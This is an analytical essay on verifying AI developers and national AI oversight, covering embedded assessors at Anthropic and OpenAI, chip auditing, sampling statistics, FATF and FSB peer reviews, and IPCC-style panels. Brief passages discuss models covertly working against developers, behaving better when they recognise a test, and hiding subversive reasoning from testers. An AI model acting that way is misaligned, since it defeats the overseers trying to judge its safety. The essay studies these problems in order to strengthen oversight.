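METR also spent 11 weeks on its own study of the speed-up. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so even with deep access METR could not give a precise figure.

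The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this study, which began in August, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. It didn't announce a much narrower right to redact until October, so METR's later reports will be a better test of that rule.

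In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their tasks are more specific than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
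| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons as the work goes on; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A report on released models only |

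In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to what Altman promised. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part in the six-week pilot and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. They can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. This is a serious limit, because catching dangers before release is one of the main reasons to put assessors inside a company.

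OpenAI also restricts how Apollo can talk to its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

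OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but he concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise, which seems fair. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and a monitor would have little reason to count it as verification.

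### Measuring computing hardware

Belfield's proposed agency would depend on companies telling their governments about very large training runs, and he describes how auditors could check that they do. Data centres would send the auditors detailed but anonymous usage records. The auditors would also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A free chip would respond in time, so a late response suggests that the chip is busy, perhaps with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the records matched what they found.

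The same method could test the claim that a quarter of the company's chips are always free for emergencies, though it could not show whether the hospitals' software would run on them. It also would not find chips in a building the company had never declared. Belfield therefore also wants a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number, along with records of who has held it. All of this is still a proposal, and no international body measures AI hardware this way.

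### How many statements to check

Nobody has time to check all 200 statements in the company's report thoroughly, so a verifier would take a sample. Suppose that 5% of the statements are false and the verifier picks 20 at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The verifier therefore finds at least one false statement 64% of the time. More generally, if a share p of the statements is false, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

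1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of statements that are false | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 119 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

The formula assumes a very long report. If the report has 200 statements and ten are false, the verifier does slightly better, because no check repeats an earlier one. Twenty checks find at least one false statement 66% of the time, and 51 are enough for 95%.

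The table also shows that verifiers with poor access need more checks. If a verifier sees too little evidence to recognise half of the false statements, the effect is the same as if there were half as many to find. When 5% of statements are false, this verifier needs 119 checks instead of 59.

Random checks are more promising for chips. If 1% of the chips that a data centre reports as idle are secretly in use, about 300 random challenges will find at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the centre reports ten thousand idle chips or a million. A computer can easily send 300 challenges, while 300 interviews would take months.

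However, a random sample is a poor way to check one crucial statement. If the hospitals' safety depends on the claim about the backup, a sample of 59 out of 200 statements has only a 30% chance of including it. The verifier should always check the few most important statements and sample randomly from the rest.

These figures hold only if every statement is equally likely to be sampled. If the company chooses the 20 statements, it can take them all from the 190 true ones, and the chance of finding a false one falls from 64% to zero. Even 190 checks chosen this way would find nothing. The company can skew the sample without intending to deceive anyone, because a manager asked for examples will naturally offer the ones with the best records, and statements with poor records are more likely to be wrong.

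A right to withhold material can have the same effect. Suppose the company can declare ten of its 200 statements confidential, and it picks the only ten that are false. Even a perfectly random sample of the other 190 will then contain no errors.

To address this, the company should hand over the complete numbered list before anyone knows which numbers the verifier will draw, and the verifier should publish any refusals. Transluce plans to do something similar at OpenAI by reporting what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

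### Models that behave differently when tested

A well-chosen sample of tests can still mislead if the model recognises it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Cotra raises a related problem with the results companies report on benchmarks for alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). It is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

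A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some claims much more than others. It could affect a claim that the model never misleads users, but it has no effect on how many hospitals have contracts for the model or how long an outage lasted.

Car regulators faced a similar difficulty with diesel engines, which were often much cleaner in the laboratory than in traffic. Since 2017 the EU has also tested new car models on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of real use. The hospitals could compare how the model ranked actual patients with how it ranked invented ones in a test, and a large difference would show that the test was a poor guide. Real records raise privacy problems, though, and rare failures seldom appear in them. If the model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million patients, there is a 90% chance that the records of 100,000 patients contain no example.

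Testers can also read a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it is probably in a test, they can give its good behaviour less weight. But this works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. One of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

### Secrecy

Verification often requires evidence that companies have good reasons to keep secret. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a competitor that improved its models faster would also reach any dangerous capabilities sooner.

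The verifier can also be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information was lost, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An international monitor holding secrets from every leading company would attract much more capable attackers, including governments.

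The safest way to protect the secrets is to avoid collecting them. In the chip challenges, for example, the auditor receives only a yes or a no. Assessors who have to read confidential documents can do so on the company's premises and equipment, as both Anthropic and OpenAI arrange, and take away only their conclusions.

When a report is redacted, the public has to trust its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. It helps if somebody outside the company sees the full version. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but belongs to the same organisation. An international monitor should want the full version to go to a public authority. Sharing it with the assessors' home government would be easiest to arrange, though other governments might not trust that government.

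### When companies set the terms

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do the job because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and because it has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, it takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR also publishes its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

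Gyges's criticism is most persuasive when an assessor reports good news. When an assessor that depends on a company's goodwill publishes something unwelcome, as METR did about the early-warning threshold, the finding is credible. A report that nothing is wrong is much weaker evidence, because the company may have kept the assessor away from the problems. The silent exit that METR offered in early 2026 adds to the problem. If companies with embarrassing results are more likely to leave, the published findings come from a sample that the companies have partly chosen.

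An international monitor could therefore use these assessments as warnings and leads, but it should not accept them as proof that a company is safe. To rely on them more heavily, it would need to choose the questions and samples itself, and to know that its access would continue after an unwelcome finding. A company could agree to these terms, but only a law can stop it from withdrawing later. The EU's AI Act secures some of this access by letting the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

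The embedded assessors study dangerous models and the safeguards around them, so the monitor needs another way to check the hospitals' shared dependence. Hospitals and their vendors hold their own contracts, and a health ministry could check the company's figure of 40 against those contracts without the company's permission.

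## Reviewing a country's oversight by its peers

A health ministry can check an AI company's figures against hospital contracts only if the law lets it see the contracts and its staff ask for them. In a peer review, officials from other governments examine whether a government has such powers and uses them.

Countries do not yet review each other's oversight of AI, but three bodies have long run such reviews in other fields. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It and its regional partners review about 200 countries and territories. The FSB reviews how its members regulate finance. The OECD runs many kinds of review, and its Working Group on Bribery probably runs the strictest, which examines whether countries punish companies for bribing foreign officials.

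### The steps of a review

| | FATF | FSB | OECD bribery group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 recommendations, plus 11 outcomes that show whether the system works | The financial standards that bear on the chosen topic | A binding convention from 1997 and later recommendations |
| Reviewers | Officials from several countries | 3–5 people for a country, 7–8 for a theme | Officials from two countries |
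| Site visit | About two weeks | Brief | Several days |
| Ratings | Yes, for laws and for results | None under its handbook, though a 2026 review gave them | No overall rating |
| First follow-up | After three years, sooner for the weakest | After one to two years | After two years |

Members should agree on the standard before anyone applies it. In October 2026 the FSB published a study of how it writes its recommendations, based partly on interviews with 18 current and former leaders. According to FinWave Japan's *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証* (2026), the study found that reviewers had sometimes judged countries against documents that had not asked members to implement anything. A government with a poor review could fairly complain about that. Under the FATF's (2022) procedures for its current round, reviewers apply the standard as it stands on the day the country's written submission is due. AI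 rules change so often that an AI review would need a similar cut-off date. The bribery group has the firmest basis of the three, because a treaty binds its members. In all three bodies, politics affects this first step, because the governments that write a standard are likely to write down what they already do.

The reviewed government then describes its own oversight. Under the FSB's (2017) review handbook, members have two months to answer a questionnaire, and reviewers may also ask for laws, guidance and data. The bribery group also asks about individual cases, so a country with good laws but no prosecutions has to explain why. In FATF reviews, the burden of proof is on the country, which must show both that it meets the standard and that its system works. If reviewers had to prove that a regulator was failing, keeping no records would help the regulator.

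The choice of reviewers is also political. At the FSB, members nominate experts, and a committee chair picks the team for expertise, independence and regional balance. Each expert's home authority pays all costs, including travel, so poorer members can afford to send fewer people. The bribery group takes its examiners from only two countries, so each examiner has more influence than a member of a larger FATF team. A government that expects criticism therefore has an interest in which two countries are chosen.

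Reviewers next ask for documents and visit the country. FATF assessors can request documents, which the country may redact if necessary. FSB reviewers can meet companies only if the reviewed country agrees. This restriction is a serious weakness, because companies may know best whether anyone enforces the rules. The bribery group's examiners routinely meet business people, lawyers and civil society groups as well as officials.

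Permanent staff at the FSB lead the drafting of each country report, whose main text runs to about 15 pages. The staff are supposed to distinguish failures caused by a lack of staff or legal powers from those caused by unwillingness. The government can correct errors and add its objections to the final report. The bribery group also lets the country comment on the draft. The FATF's process is longer, with two drafts, a check by outside reviewers for quality and consistency, and a face-to-face meeting. The extra rounds catch mistakes, but they also give a government more chances to argue for softer wording.

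The report then goes to a meeting of all the members. The FSB decides by consensus, which it defines to mean that no country can block a decision a clear majority supports. The bribery group likewise doesn't let the reviewed country block its own report. The FATF's members normally discuss two or three reports at each meeting, and delegations can challenge the ratings. Governments lobby hardest at this stage, and they can ask allies to speak for them.

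Ratings make lobbying more worthwhile because outsiders remember a grade better than 15 pages of analysis. The FATF grades laws on a four-point scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and results on another from "high" to "low". The FSB's handbook rules out grades, but in October 2026 an FSB review of public funding for failing banks graded 19 jurisdictions, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制* (2026). Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard. Mainland China was "materially non-compliant" overall, although it did better on recovering public money afterwards. The European Union also received a failing grade, according to Wood's *Q&A* (2026).

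All three bodies publish their reports. A country can ask the FSB to remove highly market-sensitive information but not politically embarrassing facts. An AI review could adopt the same rule for details that would help an attacker.

The reviews differ most in their follow-up. An FSB member sends a short note on its progress one to two years after its review. If it lags, the other members can send a letter, discuss the matter with it or publish their concerns. The bribery group expects a written report after two years, and can issue public statements or send a high-level delegation. The FATF gives each country a list of key actions to complete within three years, according to NUP (2026), a university in Cyprus. Countries with the worst results go straight into a year of observation, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence, and those that don't fix the problems go on the *grey list*,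 a public list of countries under increased monitoring.

Reviews are also infrequent. The FSB plans about three country reviews a year, according to its handbook, so each member's turn comes every eight years. The FATF's current cycle takes six years, down from about ten (FATF, 2022). An AI review completed in December 2020 would have predated ChatGPT by almost two years. An AI body would need shorter updates between full reviews, or reviews of a single theme across all members.

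A body could review all 193 UN members in six years with the equivalent of 11 to 21 full-time officials, if each review took as much work as a Financial Stability Board (FSB) country review. An FSB review takes three to five people about five to six weeks each, or 15 to 30 person-weeks. The body would have to do about 32 reviews a year, which comes to between 480 and 970 person-weeks. This estimate leaves out permanent staff and the time of the governments under review, and FSB country reviews usually cover only one or two topics. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

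### A twelve-month review of an imaginary regulator

Imagine a country of 12 million people with 60 hospitals and an AI authority that has 70 staff. Five reviewers from five countries examine it: a senior official who leads the team, a bank supervisor, a regulator of hospital safety, a lawyer, and an engineer from a national AI institute. Two permanent staff of the reviewing body help them. The team could follow a timetable close to the FSB's:

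- Months 1–2: the members agree on the scope and the standard, and choose the team.
- Months 3–4: the authority answers the questionnaire.
- Month 5: the team studies the answers and asks for documents.
- Month 6: the team visits for a week.
- Months 7–8: the team writes a draft.
- Month 9: the government replies.
- Months 10–11: the other members discuss the report and the ratings, and approve it.
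- Month 12: the body publishes the report, with a date for the follow-up.

The team keeps to four questions, because a week is short.

| Question | Evidence the team asks for |
|---|---|
| Can the authority make a vendor name the model inside its product? | The law, and every request the authority has made under it |
| Does it know which suppliers essential services depend on? | Its register of suppliers, and the contracts of ten hospitals that the team picks at random |
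| Can it respond quickly when a shared model fails? | Logs of its last three incidents, and phone records from the hospitals |
| Can it act against the wishes of the ministry that promotes AI? | Rules on its budget and appointments, and any decisions the ministry has reversed |

The first finding is that the authority's register doesn't show when hospitals depend on the same model. The law lets the authority demand the name of any model in a product used by a hospital, so the team rates the law as compliant. But the authority has not used this power in three years. Its register lists the companies that sold the software, but not whose models they use. When the team checks ten hospitals' contracts and asks the vendors, it finds that six of the ten rely on the same model through four different vendors. Ten hospitals are too few to estimate the national share precisely, but they are enough to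 show the gap in the register. The team rates the results as low.

In month 9, the government objects that the authority never needed the power because vendors answer voluntary requests. The team asks to see the requests and learns that the authority wrote to 11 vendors and three replied. The rating stays low, and the published report includes both the objection and the figures.

In the second finding, by contrast, the results are better than the law. The law requires vendors, but not hospitals, to report failures, so the authority has no right to hear from the people who see the effects. The team rates the law as partly compliant. But in each of the last three incidents, the authority's staff phoned every affected hospital within four hours, and they helped two of the hospitals find spare ambulances. The team rates the results as substantial, one grade below the top, because the arrangement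 depends on a few experienced people and could end when they leave.

A single rating for each subject would hide these differences. A government that wanted to look good could easily improve the second rating by passing a law, but the first would improve only if its officials started to send letters and chase the replies.

### Which standard a review could use today

No existing text sets out how governments should oversee systemic risk from AI, in the broad sense used here. The best starting point is probably the OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. They cover safe and accountable AI and suitable government policies, and nearly 50 governments have accepted them. China has not, but it endorsed a version that the G20 based on them. The principles are too general to rate a government against, so somebody would have to write a separate methodology for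 AI, like the FATF's, which breaks each recommendation into points an assessor can check.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has the widest support, since all 193 members at the time adopted it. The United States was not a member then, but it rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The Council of Europe's convention has the strongest legal force and requires each party to have an effective way of overseeing compliance, but it covers only human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

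The FSB's 12 sound practices for AI are more specific, but they are for financial firms, which "should consider" them (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). Reviewers who used them to grade governments would repeat the mistake that the FSB has just found in its own reviews.

Representation is another problem. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the seven G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. Most of those 118 might reasonably refuse a review against rules they had no hand in writing. Reviews could start before this is settled. Under the FSB's handbook, reviewers can study a theme for which no standard exists and recommend that someone write one. A first AI review could ask all willing governments the four questions from the imaginary case,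 publish the answers without ratings, and leave grading until members agree on what a good answer would be.

Two kinds of country review already cover AI policy. The OECD published reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024. Its staff examined areas such as research, skills, computing power, and the use of AI by companies and public services, and recommended improvements. These reviews are useful to a government that wants to benefit more from AI, but they were not designed to check whether a regulator uses its powers or whether hospitals share a supplier.

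UNESCO's readiness assessment, which dozens of countries have begun or finished, has a wider range of questions, covering laws, social effects, the economy, education and science, and technical infrastructure. A national team or a local expert gathers the answers with UNESCO's help. The result shows a government where its laws and institutions are weak, and UNESCO doesn't use it to rank countries. But officials from other governments don't examine the answers, nobody rates how well the oversight works, and governments face little pressure to follow the recommendations.

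### What grey-listing does to capital flows

The FATF's grey list is the best-known case of a review with consequences. Banks tend to check customers from a listed country more closely, and some investors stay away. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimated that listing was associated, on average, with a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP.

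The effect of listing is hard to estimate because the FATF doesn't list countries at random. Suppose that inflows to a listed country fall from 10% of GDP to 4%, while inflows to a similar unlisted country fall from 10% to 8%. The simplest estimate of the effect is the difference between the two falls, or 4% of GDP. But if the listed country also had a coup that year, some of the 4% is due to the coup.

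Kida and Paetzold dealt with this by using an algorithm to select, from a large set of other factors, those that best predicted capital inflows and those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both groups constant. This is better than choosing a few factors by hand, because it catches influences a researcher might overlook, but it can't correct for something nobody measured, such as a banking scandal that frightened investors and also drew the FATF's attention. The separate estimates for direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows add up to 9.5% of GDP, well above the estimate for the total, which suggests that none of these figures is very precise. The evidence that listing does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the harm is as large as 7.6% of GDP.

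Using different data, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect when they counted payments between countries on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. Listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. The number of payments doesn't measure their value, so the two results don't conflict directly.

The pressure seems to change laws. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than other countries did. NUP reports that, more recently, Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa completed their action plans and left the list.

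The FSB has no such list, and its members have been slower to act. A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* notes that the FSB actively monitors agreed reforms, but the FSB (2026) acknowledged that countries were carrying them out more slowly than before. It mainly blames national laws, market structures and politics, according to FinWave Japan, and will examine its own follow-up in 2027. Since the FSB and the FATF differ in many other ways, this contrast doesn't prove that lists work better than letters. But an AI body should expect to be in the FSB's position, because banks have a legal reason to care about money laundering in a country they deal with, while no comparable group of companies has to care whether a foreign health ministry knows who supplies its hospitals' AI.

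### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In June 2007, a team from the IAEA spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which belonged to the same ministry as the office that promoted nuclear power. The reviewers accepted that the regulator was independent in practice and suggested that the law could make this clearer. They also recommended that Japan clarify how the regulator's role differed from that of a second safety body. Overall, they praised the country's legal framework as comprehensive.

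On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 metres into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was protected against waves of only about six metres. The flooding cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but reported this to the regulator only four days before the disaster. A Japanese parliamentary commission found that the regulator had nevertheless known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a new one outside the industry ministry.

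The reviewers saw the right weakness but gave it too little weight. They judged the regulator's independence mainly by how it was set up, in talks with the regulator itself. They might have reached a different conclusion if they had asked for examples of costly safety measures the regulator had imposed against TEPCO's wishes. The procedure also failed later. The IAEA normally sends a second team after a few years to check on progress, but only when a government invites it, and no such team went to Japan before the accident.

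Japan's case shows that a captured regulator can still receive a favourable review. Readers of a good report on an AI authority therefore have reason to ask what questions the reviewers asked and whether they heard from anyone outside the authority. A single case can't show what the review changed, because nobody knows what Japan would have done without it. It also can't show that a harsher report would have prevented the disaster, since the government might have ignored it, and changing the law would not by itself have raised the sea wall.

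### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Since 2016, teams of foreign experts have visited countries that volunteer for the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. The experts and national officials together score the country from 1 to 5 on about 50 indicators, including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. More than 100 countries had taken part by 2020, and researchers could then compare the scores with how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic.

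Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) compared reported COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020 with countries' scores on the WHO evaluation and on the Global Health Security Index, which researchers compile from public information without peer review. Countries with better scores tended to report more deaths per million, with correlations of 0.37 for the WHO evaluation and 0.31 for the index. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including age, neither score predicted deaths.

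Reported deaths are a poor measure, though. Countries with good laboratories find more of their cases, and they also tend to have older populations, which suffer more from the virus. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. It assumes that in a reference country the virus kills 5 in every 1,000 people over 65 and 0.2 in every 1,000 younger people.

| Per million people | Older country, good laboratories | Younger country, poor laboratories |
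|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Reported deaths | 900 | 200 |
| Actual deaths | 900 | 600 |
| Deaths expected for its ages | 1,160 | 440 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.78 | 1.36 |

The country with the older population did four and a half times as badly as the younger country on reported deaths. After adjusting for unreported deaths and age, the older country did better than expected and the younger country did worse than expected.

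Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made this correction with real data. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the normal number for the period, compared them with the number expected for each country's age structure, and accounted for income. Countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index now had fewer deaths. But the result disappeared when they used estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead. Several of the researchers had worked on the index.

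However, another careful study, by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022), compared preparedness scores, including those of the WHO evaluation, with estimated infections and death rates in 177 countries and territories. After adjusting for age and other factors, it found no meaningful link. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The early studies therefore seem to have been wrong to suggest that prepared countries did worse, but nobody has firmly shown that they did better.

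All these studies compare countries at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effect of preparedness from other differences between high-scoring and low-scoring countries. They also test whether the scores predict deaths, not whether the reviews helped, and reviews could help every country even if the scores predicted nothing. To test the reviews, a body could draw lots to decide which countries go first. If 40 governments volunteered for AI reviews and 20 were reviewed in the first two years, the body could then ask all 40 to list the AI suppliers of ten randomly chosen hospitals and see whether the reviewed governments did better. With so few countries, this test would detect only a large effect, but the body has to choose an order anyway, and drawing lots would add no expense.

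The pandemic also showed that a country may not use the powers it has. The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index in 2019, then had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. Reviewers can count a country's laboratories before a crisis, but they have no good way to score whether its president will listen to advice.

### Leniency, box-ticking and unequal pressure

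Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) tested the worry that states will be lenient with each other, using the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states comment on each other's human-rights records. They studied tens of thousands of recommendations and found that states did criticise their strategic partners less severely. But governments were more likely to accept a partner's criticism than similar criticism from a state with weaker ties. Partners may choose recommendations that they know will be welcome, and accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. Still, the finding suggests that reviewers with no close ties to the country should establish the facts and the ratings, and a friendly government could then press for the changes.

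Leniency also depends on how a body designs its reviews. Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen (2019) surveyed and interviewed participants in five peer reviews, who felt much more pressure in some than in others. The subject under review did not explain the difference, so there is no reason to assume that AI reviews would be especially lenient or tough. The study measured how much pressure officials felt, which may differ from how much they changed. The problem is also not limited to peer review, since IMF staff, who are not peers, faced complaints before 2008 that their surveillance was too lenient.

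The evidence for box-ticking is stronger. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman studied this gap between law and practice in an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. International rules require such firms to identify their customers, yet 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Some emails mentioned the rules, but this did not make firms more likely to follow them. Because the emails were assigned at random, this is much better evidence of cause than any comparison between countries.

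The FATF replies that it now rates results as well as laws. It began doing so after the experiment, so the experiment can't show whether the change worked. The 97% figure is at least evidence that its assessors no longer give high marks for laws alone. With the government's consent, AI reviewers could also run a similar experiment by writing to hospital software vendors as ordinary customers, asking which model is in the product, and counting how many answer.

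The complaint that pressure falls mostly on weaker states is largely justified in the FATF's case. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for identifying companies' real owners, which is central to fighting money laundering, but the country was not put on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025. A small country that depended on foreign capital would have had more reason to keep the requirement. The FATF accepted part of the criticism in 2024, when it changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors. It expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries under active review.

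Peer reviewers do sometimes criticize large countries. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The OECD bribery group sent its examiners back for an extra review and published a severe report in 2008, and Britain passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. British lawyers and campaigners had wanted reform for years, so the group deserves only some of the credit. The FSB failed both China and the European Union in its October ratings, which also shows that officials will give powerful members bad marks when the standard is clear and the subject is technical.

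An AI body would need that willingness even more than the FATF does, because oversight matters most in the countries with the largest AI companies. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes peer reviews as an obligation of membership. The United States and China have both accepted that obligation, but neither has accepted anything similar for AI.

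## Assessing the science through expert panels

Peer reviewers judge a government's conduct, while a scientific panel assesses published evidence. If a health ministry has never asked vendors which models they sell, peer reviewers should criticise it, but a scientific panel would have no reason to mention the omission. The panel has no power to inspect, so it could not find out which model the country's hospitals use. If nobody has studied a question, the panel can only point out the gap.

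### How the climate panel works

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. It does no research of its own. Scientists write its reports without pay, and a full set has appeared every five to eight years.

For the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports began to appear in 2021, governments and observer organisations nominated 2,858 people. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chose 721 of them. A team of 234 wrote the report on the physical science of the climate, which went through three rounds of comments.

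| Round | Who commented | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Any expert who registered | 23,462 |
| Second draft | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft | Governments | 3,158 |
| Total | | 78,007 |

The authors must answer every comment in writing, giving a reason if they reject it, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. Each chapter also has *review editors*, who did not write it and who check that the authors have taken the comments seriously. Answering 78,007 comments at five minutes each would take about 6,500 hours, or 28 hours for each of the 234 authors. On a panel of 40, each member would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

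The authors use a fixed vocabulary to express certainty. They rate their *confidence* in a finding from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use *likelihood* terms. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. This keeps the authors consistent with one another, but readers may still misunderstand them. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the number beside the words helped.

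Government delegates then try to reach consensus on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. In 2021 this took two weeks for about 40 pages. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

The main argument for having governments approve the summary of an expert panel's report is that they cannot easily disown a text they have approved, though they sometimes do. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. Governments can also remove information during approval. In 2014 delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income because some governments feared that the groups would be used against them in negotiations. The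 charts stayed in the report's chapters, which far fewer people read.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when the two are out of balance. The cuts to the 2014 summary sacrificed some credibility for legitimacy. Nobody knows whether the governments that demanded them would otherwise have rejected the whole summary, so it is unclear whether the trade was a good one.

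### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007 the IPCC's report on the impacts of climate change put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". This was physically impossible because many of the glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on one glaciologist's remarks. The date may have begun as a misprint of 2350, the year by which a 1996 paper had predicted that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by four fifths.

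The reviewers came close to catching the error. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, and the authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions. Another reviewer cited evidence that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors answered that they had been unable to obtain the references. The sentence stayed in, and the IPCC did not express regret for it until January 2010. Line-by-line approval could not have helped, because it covers only the summary and the claim was in a chapter.

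The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to examine the procedures. It judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended many changes, and the IPCC adopted most of them:

- clearer rules for using sources that have had no scientific review;
- guidance to review editors on making sure that authors deal with the most important comments;
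- a procedure for correcting errors after publication;
- a policy on conflicts of interest;
- an executive committee that can act between meetings of all the governments;
- stricter guidance on how to express uncertainty.

The Dutch environmental assessment agency also checked the report's main conclusions on regional impacts and found no error that undermined them. However, it admitted that it had wrongly told the IPCC that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct share is 26%.

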